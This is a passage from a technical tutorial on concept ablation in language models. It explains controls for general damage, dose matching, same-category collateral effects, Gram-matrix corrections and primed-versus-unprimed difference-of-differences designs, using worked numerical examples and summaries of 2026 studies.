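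| Scores fell well below those of intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia without answer options (TriviaQA), analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summarisation, writing sonnets |
| Much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), answered directly or with written reasoning |

After ablation, Sonnet 4.5 did as well as before on some tests but worse than a smaller model on others. If ablation had weakened the model overall, we would have expected it to do somewhat worse on all of them.

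This pattern still has more than one possible explanation. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the model needs its J-lens representations to work out an abstract description of the context and generate content from it. But the tests on which performance held up also require the model to produce less of the answer itself. For example, MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but MMLU supplies the possible answers, and a damaged model may still be able to select a correct answer that it couldn't produce.

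Longer answers also give errors more chances to accumulate. If ablation made the model get 2% of letters wrong, the model would still get 98% of one-letter answers right, but it would decode a 100-letter cipher perfectly only 13% of the time. The mathematics results suggest that length is not the whole explanation, because ablation harmed answers with written reasoning less than direct answers to the same problems, even though the reasoned answers were much longer. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold internally.

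Even if scores on unrelated tests hold up, this experiment can't show that an ablation is specific to one concept, because the ten vectors removed at each position depend on what is active there. On a question about the young of the animal that barks, they might include "dog", "animal" and "pet", and a failure wouldn't show which of them mattered. The experiment is evidence that some tasks depend more than others on the class of representations that J-lens vectors pick out. Attributing a failure to "dog" requires removing only "dog" and testing closely related concepts.

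### Controls for experiential language

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether ablation changes how models describe experience. They asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their streams of consciousness, and removed the ten most active J-lens vectors between 38% and 54% of the way through the layers. Each response's score was the average of Claude Opus 4.6's answers to three yes-or-no questions about experiential language. Ablation greatly reduced this score in all three models. The responses remained fluent but sounded detached and mechanical.

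Gurnee and colleagues scaled each control edit to be as large as the J-lens ablation at the same layer and token position. Some controls weakened the activation along one or ten directions, chosen from a collection by how closely they matched the activation. The collections included the model's activations on unrelated text, with or without their main J-lens components, and the directions of sparse autoencoder features. In the main experiment, size-matched controls left the score near its original level, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the change in score under ablation.

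Tests of neighbouring abilities then showed that the effect was wider than it had appeared from the first prompts. Ablation reduced experiential language in the same way when the models described another person's feelings, such as those of someone waiting by the phone for dreaded news. An experimenter who used only the stream-of-consciousness prompts might have concluded that ablation specifically removes a model's reports about itself.

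To test general writing ability, the researchers asked for short stories. Ablation again reduced experiential language, but it lowered the stories' quality only slightly, as graded by Opus 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. This rules out a general collapse in writing as the cause of the reduction. However, the two measures overlap, because the grading instructions describe the best stories as vivid, and a story with less description of experience is likely to be less vivid. Some of the small loss in quality may therefore come from the intended reduction in experiential language rather than from damage to writing ability.

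These controls don't identify which of the removed vectors mattered. In the intact models' narrations, "thinking" was among the ten strongest J-lens tokens at 58% of the position-layer combinations examined, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%. The broad ablation removed such concepts along with whatever else was active.

### Ratios of intended effect to damage

An edit that does nothing causes no damage to unrelated abilities, so a low damage score is useful only alongside the size of the intended effect. Some researchers combine the two measurements by dividing the effect on the target concept by the damage to other abilities.

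Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, planned to find the best layer for ablation by removing a concept's direction at one layer at a time. For each layer, Henry would divide the suppression of the concept on relevant prompts by the KL divergence on unrelated ones. The zone in the title is a range of layers around a peak in separation, where activations for texts with and without the concept lie far apart. Before running the analysis, Henry predicted that the ratio would be highest in the middle of this zone.

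The prediction failed. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the concept direction persisted through the later layers, and ablating it at any of them suppressed the concept about equally well. Damage was lowest in late layers, so the best ratio of suppression to damage came after the zone. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models, but these are also newer and encode word position differently, so Henry can't say whether the way they store concepts explains the difference. A companion analysis of 17 concepts in 28 models partially supported the prediction, since the zone helped to find a good region but its peak didn't identify the best layer.

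If suppression is the same at every layer, the ratio reflects only the damage. Late edits probably do less damage because few layers come after them. For the same reason, they may come too late to stop the model from using the concept. Henry's evidence can't settle this because it mostly concerns loss of separation rather than changes in behaviour. In a small behavioural test, ablating the peak layer suppressed the concept no more than a matched control did.

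Ratios also tend to favour weak edits. Halving the strength of a small push along a direction roughly halves its effect on the target but cuts the KL divergence to a quarter, because the divergence grows with the square of the strength. The ratio of effect to divergence therefore doubles, although the direction is no more specific. An edit that lowers accuracy on the target by 0.02 with a divergence of 0.001 has a ratio of 20. One that lowers accuracy by 0.80 with a divergence of 0.1 has a ratio of only 8, but only this second edit comes close to removing the concept. A fair comparison requires edits with similar effects on the target.

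Naihin and Stambler make such a comparison for sparse autoencoder features. A standard autoencoder detects a feature by taking a dot product with the activation, so longer activations score higher even when they point in the same direction. Naihin and Stambler's version depends mainly on the angle between the feature and the activation, measured by cosine similarity. They ablated increasing numbers of the features that best identified a concept and separated the change in the model's output scores into intended and collateral effects.

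| Autoencoder | Intended/collateral ratio, fewest features | Ratio, most features | Collateral effect, most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Cosine-scored | 8.4 | 21.8 | 0.017 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives intended effects of about 0.42 and 0.37. With the most features removed, both ablations affected the target to a similar degree, but the standard one caused about 18 times as much collateral change. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to features that respond to the length of the activation regardless of its content. Removing them to ablate one concept also affects many others. The result comes from one layer of Qwen3-8B, but it shows that testing only one number of removed features can mislead, since the two ratios looked fairly similar when the fewest were removed.

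### Suppressing a representation only partly

If a unit in the model responds to several concepts, setting it to zero removes its contribution to all of them. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested whether partial suppression is more precise. They edited individual activation coordinates or sparse autoencoder features rather than concept directions. They used Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 with five labelled datasets covering categories such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech.

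Full masking set the units most active for a concept to zero. The partial methods reduced them by amounts that depended on the unit or its activation. For their own method, the researchers first recorded how each unit's activations were distributed for every concept in the dataset. They used these distributions to calculate the probability that a given activation came from the target concept, treating all concepts as equally likely beforehand. They then multiplied the activation by one minus this probability.

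Suppose the target is "sports" in a dataset with four news topics, and a feature has an activation of 10. If that value indicates sports with 90% probability, the method reduces the activation to 1. If the value is equally common in all four topics, the probability is 25% and the method reduces the activation only to 7.5. Values far from the feature's usual range for sports stay unchanged.

Fereidouni and colleagues scored each edit by subtracting the average drop in accuracy on the other concepts from the drop on the target concept. They calculated the same difference for the model's confidence, and measured the increase in perplexity separately. Partial suppression did better than full masking in most settings, and their own method raised perplexity least.

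This partial method also benefited more from the autoencoder than full masking did. Editing autoencoder features scored better than editing the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons with this method, in all 40 with another partial method called AURA, and in only 19 of 40 with full masking. Autoencoder features separated the concepts better, but this helped little when the edit did not depend on how strongly each feature was active.

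The lower perplexity may partly reflect a smaller edit, since partial suppression leaves more of the activation in place. This is less of a problem for the difference score, because an edit that barely affects the target can't score well. But the difference score averages over the other concepts, so it can understate harm to a closely related one. If removing "sports" lowered accuracy on "business" by 30 points and didn't affect the other two topics, the average drop would be only 10 points.

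An experimenter can suppress a concept direction partly by subtracting a chosen fraction λ of the component:

h′ = h − λ(h·d)d

With λ = 1 this is ordinary directional ablation, and with λ = 0.5 it halves each activation's component along d. Unlike the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, it reduces that component by the same proportion in every activation, whatever concept produced it. But the experimenter can vary λ to see whether the target concept fails before other abilities do.

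### Dose-response curves and performance-matched lesions

Severe general damage to a model makes any other loss hard to interpret. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, caused such damage when they zeroed a model's weights, which changes the model permanently, unlike an edit to its activations. They tested how well six multilingual models' activations on the text of *The Little Prince* could predict recordings of brain activity from 112 people who listened to it in English, Chinese or French.

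The researchers found a core of weights that mattered for all three languages and zeroed the most important 1%. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity fell by 60% across the brain. They take this as evidence that a small shared core supports the match between models and brains.

In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing at random among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model did much worse than that because it gave the correct tokens almost no probability. A model in that state may predict brain activity poorly regardless of what the removed weights did. Cui and colleagues also compared the core lesion with random lesions, but removing randomly chosen weights controls for general damage only if it disrupts the model to a similar degree.

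Their lesions of language-specific weights give better evidence of selectivity. These lesions preserved the models' overall function and kept the three languages separate in their activations, but made the models worse at predicting brain activity mainly in native speakers of the language whose weights were lesioned. General damage would more likely have worsened predictions for all three groups.

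A dose-response curve would help interpret the core lesion. The experimenter could remove increasing fractions of the core weights, such as 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.1%, and measure both perplexity and brain prediction each time. If brain prediction falls while perplexity has barely changed, general failure of the model is an unlikely cause. If it falls only once perplexity has risen sharply, the lesion gives little evidence that the core weights have a specific role in brain prediction.

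The experimenter also needs a performance-matched lesion, which removes other weights until the model's general performance is as poor as it is after the core lesion. Suppose a core lesion and a random lesion each raise perplexity from 7 to 12. If they lower brain-prediction scores by 30% and 28%, general damage could explain nearly all of the core lesion's effect. If the random lesion lowers the scores by only 5%, general damage would not explain most of the effect.

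The same design works for concept directions. The dose is λ or the number of directions removed, and accuracy on questions about the concept replaces brain prediction as the outcome. Matching on perplexity alone is risky, because two models with the same perplexity can have lost different abilities. If the questions about dogs require two steps of inference, the control edit should also lower accuracy on two-step questions about unrelated subjects by as much as removing the concept does.

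## Control concepts and collateral damage within a category

Removing "dog" may also weaken "cat", "horse" and every other animal, even when tests of unrelated abilities rule out general damage. To check for this, researchers need a control concept from the same category as the target.

### Removing the control concept and testing it

When the target concept is "dog", researchers can use "cat" as a control in two ways. They can remove "cat" and ask the model about dogs, which shows whether the dog direction matters more for dog questions than a similar direction does. Or they can remove "dog" and ask about cats, which measures same-category collateral, the harm to other concepts in the target's category.

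These tests can support different conclusions. Suppose removing "dog" lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on dog questions and 30 on cat questions, while removing "cat" lowers accuracy on dog questions by only 5. This could happen if the dog direction contains most of what the model uses to represent animals in general and the cat direction contains little of it. Researchers whose only control was removing "cat" and asking about dogs would correctly conclude that dog questions depend on the dog direction in particular, but they would miss that cat questions depend on that direction too.

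When a study has several targets, the same test can serve as a control for one ablation and measure the collateral damage from another. For example, removing "cat" and asking about dogs provides a control for the dog ablation and measures the collateral damage from the cat ablation. A table covering every pair of concepts would give both results for each target.

### Matching the control to the target

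An unrelated control, such as the word Wang and Reid used, can't show whether the removed direction represents dogs or all animals. Either way, the model could still answer questions about hammers after removing that direction, and removing "hammer" would leave its answers about dogs intact.

Unrelated concepts also tend to survive easily when another concept is removed. The project page *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms* describes tests on an image model that classified pictures by layout, shape and type of line. The dataset combined these attributes independently, and after one was removed, the model generally still classified the others accurately. Dogs and cats have far more in common than a layout and a shape do, so this result is little evidence that removing one would leave the other intact.

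Unrelated controls are still useful alongside related ones. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) used both to test an edit to an image generator. The edit pushed the model towards drawing cats, which is closer to steering than to ablation. On 40 prompts for dogs, the edit replaced the dog with a cat, while a random edit of the same strength did not. On 40 prompts for trucks, the two edits damaged the trucks equally, and the cat edit also added cats to five images. The truck prompts alone would have suggested that the harm to other objects came only from the strength of the edit. But the dog prompts may overstate the effect of similarity, because every pair of examples used to make the edit contrasted a cat with a dog.

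If the target is "dog" and the control is "okapi", a difference in how removal affects them could reflect how often each word appeared in training, because a model may represent common and rare words differently. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) keeps the word the same and uses its other meaning as the control. For 53 ambiguous words, the researchers took neurons in GPT-2 that responded selectively to one meaning and set them to their average values. Perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and fell by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the same number of neurons that didn't separate the meanings changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. Word frequency can't explain the difference between the two meanings, but the design works only for ambiguous words, and the meanings of a word like "match" belong to different categories.

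Two concepts can have the same baseline accuracy but differ in robustness. Suppose the model answers all the dog and cat questions correctly, but the right answer's score leads the runner-up's by 3 on dog questions and by 1 on cat questions. A disturbance that cuts every lead by 2 would make the model fail all the cat questions and none of the dog questions. Researchers should therefore match concepts on the size of the lead as well as the share of correct answers.

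The control direction should be about as strong in the activation as the target direction. If it isn't, researchers should use dose matching, which means scaling the edits so that both change the activation by about the same amount. But they shouldn't scale up the edit when testing whether removing "dog" affects how the model handles cats. If the dog direction is nearly absent from activations about cats, ablating it will change those activations very little, and that small change is part of what makes the ablation specific.

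### How overlap weakens a neighbouring concept

The squared-cosine rule for a poorly matched direction also applies to neighbouring concepts. Let a and b be unit directions for "dog" and "cat", with a cosine similarity of c. Removing a from the vector b leaves b − ca, whose reading along b is

b·b − c(a·b) = 1 − c²

A pure "cat" activation therefore loses a quarter of its reading if c = 0.5, but only 1% if c = 0.1.

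The loss looks much larger in an activation that is mostly about dogs. If h = 10a + b and c = 0.5, the reading along b is 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6, although only 1 of the 6 comes from b itself. Removing a leaves b − 0.5a, whose reading along b is 0.75. The "cat" reading falls by 87.5%, mostly because the dog component no longer inflates it. In general, for h = αa + βb, the reading along b falls from αc + β to β(1 − c²). Researchers should therefore use text about cats to measure harm to "cat".

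Because of the same overlap, removing a related control concept changes the activation more than removing an unrelated one. Removing "cat" from this activation subtracts a vector of length 6, and removing "dog" subtracts one of length 10.5. Removing an unrelated direction, perpendicular to both, would subtract nothing.

Concepts in the same category may overlap because they share a component. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) discusses an account by Park and colleagues in which "bird" consists of an "animal" component plus a perpendicular component that distinguishes birds from other animals. The paper finds this kind of hierarchy in language models, but also that it doesn't require exactly perpendicular directions.

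An idealised version shows what an ablation would remove. Let p be the direction for "animal", u the refinement for dogs and w the refinement for cats, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If each animal is an equal mixture of the shared component and its own refinement, then

a = (p + u)/√2 and b = (p + w)/√2

The "cat" and "dog" directions have a cosine of 0.5. Removing "dog" from a pure "cat" activation halves its animal component, from 0.71 to 0.35. The cat refinement stays at 0.71, but the activation acquires a dog refinement of −0.35. In a pure "dog" activation, the same ablation removes everything, including the animal component. A model might then fail to predict that a dog has lungs because it has lost "animal", even though it could still predict that a cat does.

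### Twenty languages with overlapping directions

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) tested directions for twenty languages in Qwen3.6-27B. The languages' J-lens vectors had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.50, the same as in the example above.

Each prompt contained a short passage and a table assigning letters to four languages, such as K to Japanese and V to Swedish. The model had to give the letter for the passage's language, which the prompt never identified. Mazaheri replaced the activations at the last few tokens with those from another prompt, the donor, whose passage was in a different language. If the original passage was in Japanese and the donor's was in Swedish, the model should now answer V. The donor prompt used a different table, so the model couldn't copy the letter from it and had to look up the donor's language in the original table.

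Across three ways of pairing prompts with donors, the replacement at layer 39 made the model choose the letter for the donor's language 30 to 40 percentage points more often than it chose the other wrong letters on average. Mazaheri then removed one direction from the transplanted activations and measured how much less often the model chose the donor's letter.

| Direction removed | Drop at layer 39, percentage points | Drop at layer 42, percentage points |
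|---|---|---|
| Donor's language | 11.3 to 19.3 | 8.0 to 14.7 |
| Donor's language, orthogonalised | 12.7 to 21.3 | 10.0 to 12.7 |
| Random, same length removed | −1.3 to 0.7 | −1.3 to 0.7 |
| Other languages, mean | −1.7 to 1.5 | −0.3 to 1.0 |
| Other languages, worst | 1.4 to 4.2 | 1.4 to 4.2 |

The random control removed exactly as much of the activation's length as removing the donor's direction did, but it had almost no effect. General damage is also unlikely because the model's accuracy on the original passage recovered as the donor's influence fell. Removing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the donor's component lowered the rate of donor answers by 6.2, 12.5, 15.0 and 18.8 points, respectively, whereas none of the controls had an effect that grew with the dose.

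As controls, Mazaheri removed each language other than the donor's. The table's "worst" row gives the control language whose removal did the most damage, which was still far less than the damage from removing the donor's language. These results also measure collateral damage within the category, that is, how much removing one language harms answers that depend on another.

On average, the control edits for other languages subtracted a vector of length 9.6, compared with 13.63 for the correct language. The orthogonalised direction provides a fairer comparison.

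To orthogonalise the donor's direction, Mazaheri subtracted the part that a combination of the other nineteen directions could reproduce. The remainder is perpendicular to all nineteen, so removing it leaves their readings unchanged. If every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.5, the remainder would have a cosine of 0.72 with the original direction. Removing the remainder subtracted a vector of length 9.50, almost the same as for the other languages, but had as large an effect as removing the full direction. The full direction's effect therefore seems to come from what distinguishes one language from the rest.

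Removing other languages has almost no effect, which is less than the overlap alone would suggest. With a cosine of 0.5, removing another language should take away about a quarter of the donor's vector and so produce about a quarter of the main effect, or 3 to 5 points. The difference may arise because the task has the model choose between languages. In the idealised example, a pure "dog" activation has readings of 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". Removing "cat" takes away the shared component and lowers these readings to 0.75 and 0, but "dog" stays ahead and its lead grows from 0.5 to 0.75.

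Testing a model on choices between members of a category can therefore miss harm to the category itself. Mazaheri would have needed questions that depend on what languages have in common to detect such harm. At least half of the transplant's effect remained when Mazaheri removed the donor's direction, so the J-lens directions explain only part of that effect.

### Removing "dog" from an audio model

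*When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about sounds, using 200 recordings each of dogs, cats and other sounds. Each ablation removed the J-lens vector for "dog" from the activations on a dog recording at a single layer and token.

Their controls were the direction for "vehicle" and a random direction perpendicular to "dog". In the comparison across tasks, they made these edits as large as the dog edit. Matching the size was important for "vehicle", which was only weakly present in the recordings of dogs. At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "animal" first in the vocabulary, "dog" 55th and "vehicle" 695th on the median dog recording.

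The table gives the effects at layer 24, at the last token before the answer. Each number is how much more the dog ablation lowered the relevant score than the controls did on average. The scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Score measured | Extra drop from removing "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose dog, cat or other | "dog" | 0.767 |
| Identify the type of vocalisation | "bark" | 0.119 |
| Describe the sound | "dog" | 2.502 |
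| Choose animal or other | "animal" | −0.117 |

The first three effects met the study's criteria for an advantage over the controls. In the last task, removing "dog" lowered the score for "animal" slightly less than the controls did. This score should have fallen further if the dog direction contained much of what the model needed to recognise an animal, so this is some evidence that the ablation didn't remove the whole category.

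The model still answered "animal" after the dog ablation, but this is weak evidence that the ablation affected only the dog concept, because the edit came late in the network and changed a single token. By then, the model may have gathered enough information elsewhere to answer "animal". The ablation may also have suppressed the word "dog" without removing the concept. This is a particular risk with J-lens vectors at late layers. Only the vocalisation task measured a drop in the score of a different word that depends on recognising a dog, and that result is harder to interpret because the model's baseline performance on the task was limited.

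If removing "cat" from dog recordings lowered the score for "dog" as much as removing "dog" did, the effect would probably come from something the two animals share. Removing "vehicle" can't test this because it lacks the shared component. Removing "dog" from cat recordings and checking the score for "cat" would measure collateral damage directly.

Removing the dog component changed 14 of 191 correct "dog" answers, and subtracting twice that component changed 53. Wang and colleagues group all answers other than "dog" together, but the specific wrong answers would also be informative. If most were "cat", the model probably still represented an animal, but if most were "other", it may have lost the category.

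The study did include a swap between the dog and cat directions. At 1.5 times the normal strength, the swap changed 93 of 191 "dog" answers to "cat", but only 1 of 190 "cat" answers to "dog". It can't replace the missing control, because it adds one animal while removing the other. Still, the uneven result suggests that researchers should test both how removing "dog" affects "cat" and how removing "cat" affects "dog", instead of assuming the effects are equal.

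### Squared cosine and the harm to cyan

In a small network, researchers can compare the damage from an ablation with the damage that geometry predicts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained networks to compress a colour into four numbers, scaled to form a vector of length 1, and then reconstruct the colour. During training, they pulled colours labelled as red towards the first axis, using labels for fewer than 0.1% of examples.

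They then projected out the red direction and measured the mean squared error of the reconstructed colours. For an activation whose cosine with red is s, this removes a component of length s. If small changes to the activation cause proportional changes in the output, the output changes in proportion to s, and the squared error is proportional to s². The same square appears in the 1 − c² formula, where c² is the fraction lost.

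The results closely matched the prediction. Error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, while errors for lime, cyan and purple stayed at 0.00. Across all colours, squared similarity to red explained 99% of the variation in error. The researchers calculated similarity from each colour's hue, saturation and brightness. Orange has a similarity to red of about 0.67 on this measure, so the squared rule predicts an error of about 0.13. The researchers chose the most selective network of the best candidates from 60 training runs, but squared similarity still explained 95% of the variation on average across runs.

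Fraser and Wielopolski also tried to remove red permanently by setting all the weights into and out of the first axis to zero. This raised the error for red by 0.33 and, unexpectedly, the error for cyan by 0.34. Squared similarity to red now explained only 37% of the variation. The researchers explain in a blog post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, that nothing had stopped the network from also using the axis for other colours.

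Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had apparently placed it towards the negative end of the same axis. Zeroing the axis removed nearly all of the cyan activation. The network then rescaled the small remainder to length 1, so it would have reconstructed an almost arbitrary colour. A random colour has an expected error of 0.33, close to the observed error.

Ordinary directional ablation should have harmed cyan too, because it removes negative components along red as well as positive ones. The formula in the main text removes both, but the more detailed version in the appendix acts only when the component is positive. That would explain why the projection did not harm cyan.

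The problem can also arise in language models. Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction runs from negative to positive adjectives, so removing it affects both. A concept with a cosine of −0.9 with the target loses as much as one with a cosine of 0.9, so a good set of controls should include opposites as well as close neighbours.

Fraser and Wielopolski fixed the problem by training a network with five dimensions, first pushing all colours off the red axis and then pulling red towards it. Zeroing the axis then raised the error for red by 0.34 without measurably affecting cyan. Researchers who study a language model that is already trained can't reserve an axis this way, so they have to correct for overlap when they make the edit.

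### Erasing one concept while holding others fixed

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) derived such a correction for image classifiers in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Their method finds the smallest change to an activation that sets the target concept's reading to zero and keeps the readings of all other listed concepts the same.

Let C be a matrix with the concept vectors as its columns. The Gram matrix G = CᵀC contains all the dot products between them, so for unit vectors it is a table of cosines. To erase concept i from activation h, the method computes

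h′ = h − (h·cᵢ) C G⁺ eᵢ

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, and G⁺ is the inverse of G, or its closest substitute if G has no inverse. If all the concept vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, G⁺ changes nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary directional ablation.

With only "dog" and "cat", the corrected edit is

h′ = h − (h·a)(a − cb)/(1 − c²)

The vector a − cb is the dog direction orthogonalised against the cat direction b, before rescaling. It is perpendicular to b, so subtracting any multiple of it doesn't affect the reading for "cat". Mazaheri removed only the activation's component along this vector, which can leave a nonzero reading for "dog". The Gram correction subtracts as much of the vector as is needed to bring that reading to zero.

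The following table applies these edits to the pure "dog" activation from the idealised example, where "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.5.

| Edit | Dog reading | Cat reading | Animal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary ablation of "dog" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation of "dog", orthogonalised against "cat" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Gram correction with "cat" fixed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
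| Ablation of the dog refinement only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The Gram correction keeps the reading for "cat" at 0.50 but removes two thirds of the animal component. It compensates by adding 0.47 of the cat refinement, which the original activation didn't contain. A reading can therefore stay the same even when the content behind it changes.

Adding "animal" to the list of fixed concepts creates a different problem. An activation that represents an animal without specifying which one still has a positive reading for "dog", because the dog direction includes the animal component. To keep "animal" and bring "dog" to zero, the correction has to give the activation a negative dog refinement. Removing only the refinement avoids this and leaves equal readings for "dog" and "cat", as expected when an activation represents an unspecified animal.

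The correction can also underestimate how much the model relies on the target. It treats whatever "dog" shares with the fixed concepts as belonging to them, although being an animal is part of being a dog. If the model uses the shared component to answer that a dog has lungs, a corrected ablation might not affect the answer, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its dog representation for the question. Reporting both ordinary and corrected ablations would show when the choice between them matters. It made little difference in Mazaheri's experiment.

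Strong overlap also makes the correction large. With two concepts whose vectors have cosine c, it changes the activation by 1/√(1 − c²) times as much as ordinary ablation does. This factor is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. Random controls need to match the size of this larger edit. If the target's vector is an exact linear combination of the fixed ones, its reading depends entirely on theirs, so no edit can change it while holding them constant.

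Replacing a concept with another from the same category can preserve what the two share, without the need for a Gram matrix. In the idealised example, the animal component cancels in b − a. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used such differences to steer models' answers about where a place is. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China, for example, should leave the model's answers of Eastern Asia and Asia unchanged, while moving it to France should change them to Western Europe and Europe.

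In Llama 3.1 8B, edits meant to preserve both larger regions changed the country in 42% of cases, and the model still ranked each larger region first in 85%. When the regions were supposed to change as well, they changed in 56% and 63% of cases. A simpler way of finding the directions preserved the regions slightly more often (87%) but changed the country less often (29%). Sakata and colleagues measured these rates separately, so the 85% includes places whose country never changed and whose regions were therefore easy to preserve. The preservation rate among places whose country did change would better measure collateral damage.

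## Primed and unprimed conditions

Same-category controls compare one concept with another. Experimenters can also compare the effects of removing a single concept when the model is using it and when it isn't. To make the model use the concept, they place a prime, text that leads the model to represent the concept, before the test. If the removal affects only that concept, removing "dog" should do a lot of harm after a prime about dogs and little harm without one. General damage should appear in both conditions.

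### Four cells and a difference of differences

Suppose the probe question is "Ben's pet has just had babies. They are called", asked in many wordings, and the target answer is "puppies". In the primed condition, an earlier sentence mentions that the pet barks at the postman. In the unprimed condition, it mentions that the pet sleeps in the kitchen. Even then the model will often answer "puppies", because dogs are common pets. Running both conditions with and without the ablation gives four cells:

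| | Intact model | "Dog" removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primed | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Unprimed | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The difference of differences is the primed drop minus the unprimed drop:

(90 − 50) − (60 − 55) = 35 percentage points

The 5 points estimate the harm the ablation does whether or not the text suggests a dog. Subtracting them leaves an estimated 35 points of harm from losing the concept. "The young of the animal that barks" would not work as a probe question, because the question itself suggests a dog.

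A regression gives the same number. Let P be 1 in the primed condition and A be 1 after ablation, and otherwise 0. Then

accuracy = b₀ + b₁P + b₂A + b₃PA

fits the table exactly with b₀ = 60, b₁ = 30, b₂ = −5 and b₃ = −35. The last coefficient, the interaction, is the difference of differences with its sign reversed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this design for steering along a direction meant to represent truth. Instead of primed and unprimed prompts, it compares correct tokens with random ones. The interaction then measures how much more the steering shifts the correct tokens, which separates an effect on truth from a shift in the whole output distribution.

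Experimenters should report the accuracy in all four cells as well as the difference of differences. If ablation left primed accuracy at 90% and raised unprimed accuracy from 60% to 95%, the difference of differences would also be 35 points, though neither accuracy would have fallen. It is also noisy, since it combines the errors of four measurements. With 100 independent questions per cell, its standard error in this example is about 9 points. Asking the same questions in every cell usually reduces the error.

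No ablation study of a concept direction appears to have reported all four cells. The nearest ones compare inputs that involve the relevant information with inputs that don't. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular names. When the correct answer was the name a feature responds to most, removing that feature lowered the name's lead over the alternative by 0.67 on average. Removal had essentially no effect on other prompts. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) similarly compares ungrammatical and grammatical sentences. It counts candidate features as violation detectors only if removing them makes the ungrammatical sentences more likely, leaves the grammatical ones stable, and affects the ungrammatical ones more. All three criteria must hold in the same layer. The third is a difference of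 differences, and the second rules out the misleading case above, in which the whole effect comes from the comparison condition.

In these comparisons, directional ablation makes a larger edit in the primed condition because it removes only what the activation contains. If activations have a component of 3 along "dog" with the prime and 0.3 without it, ablation subtracts a vector ten times as long in the primed condition. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's length, so the disruption could be about a hundred times as large. General damage would then appear almost entirely in the primed condition and look like the loss of a concept. For example, the name features were much more active when their preferred name was the answer, and removing them from other prompts changed little.

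The four cells therefore don't replace dose matching. An experimenter can repeat them with a control direction. For each prompt, the control subtracts a vector along that direction with the same length as the vector the real ablation removes. If the control produces a difference of differences of 20 points and the real ablation produces 35, only 15 points depend on which direction was removed.

### How the scale can reverse the result

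Whether ablation seems to do more harm in the primed or unprimed condition can depend on whether harm is measured by the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. Suppose ablation lowers primed accuracy from 98% to 90% and unprimed accuracy from 60% to 45%. Accuracy drops more in the unprimed condition, when the model isn't using the concept (15 points, compared with 8). However, the error rate rises fivefold in the primed condition, from 2% to 10%, while it rises from 40% to 55% in the unprimed condition.

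Log-odds reflect such changes near the ends of the scale. For an accuracy p, they are ln(p/(1 − p)).

| | Accuracy | Drop in points | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primed | 98% to 90% | 8 | 3.89 to 2.20 | 1.69 |
| Unprimed | 60% to 45% | 15 | 0.41 to −0.20 | 0.61 |

The difference of differences is −7 percentage points in accuracy but +1.09 in log-odds. The better scale is the one on which general damage would have the same effect in both conditions. If general damage lowered the log-odds by 1 in both conditions, accuracy would fall from 98% to 94.7% with the prime and from 60% to 35.6% without it. The two drops would differ by 21 percentage points even though the damage had nothing to do with the prime.

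Log-odds don't solve the problem when accuracy in one condition is already close to chance. Suppose the intact model scores 90% with the prime and 30% without it on four-option questions, and the ablation damages it so badly that it guesses in both conditions, scoring 25%. The drops are 65 and 5 points, or 3.30 and 0.25 in log-odds. On both scales, the effect looks large and specific to the primed condition, but the unprimed drop is small only because accuracy started 5 points above chance.

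If the intact model is equally accurate in both conditions, the choice of scale doesn't affect which drop is larger. For example, if it scores 80% in both and ablation lowers its score to 50% in one and 75% in the other, the first drop is larger on every scale that rises with accuracy. Experimenters could match the starting scores by using easier questions in the unprimed condition, but they would then have to show that the two sets of questions are otherwise comparable. They can also record how far the correct answer's log probability exceeds that of a wrong answer on each question, to detect losses that don't change the model's choice.

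### Checking that the prime worked

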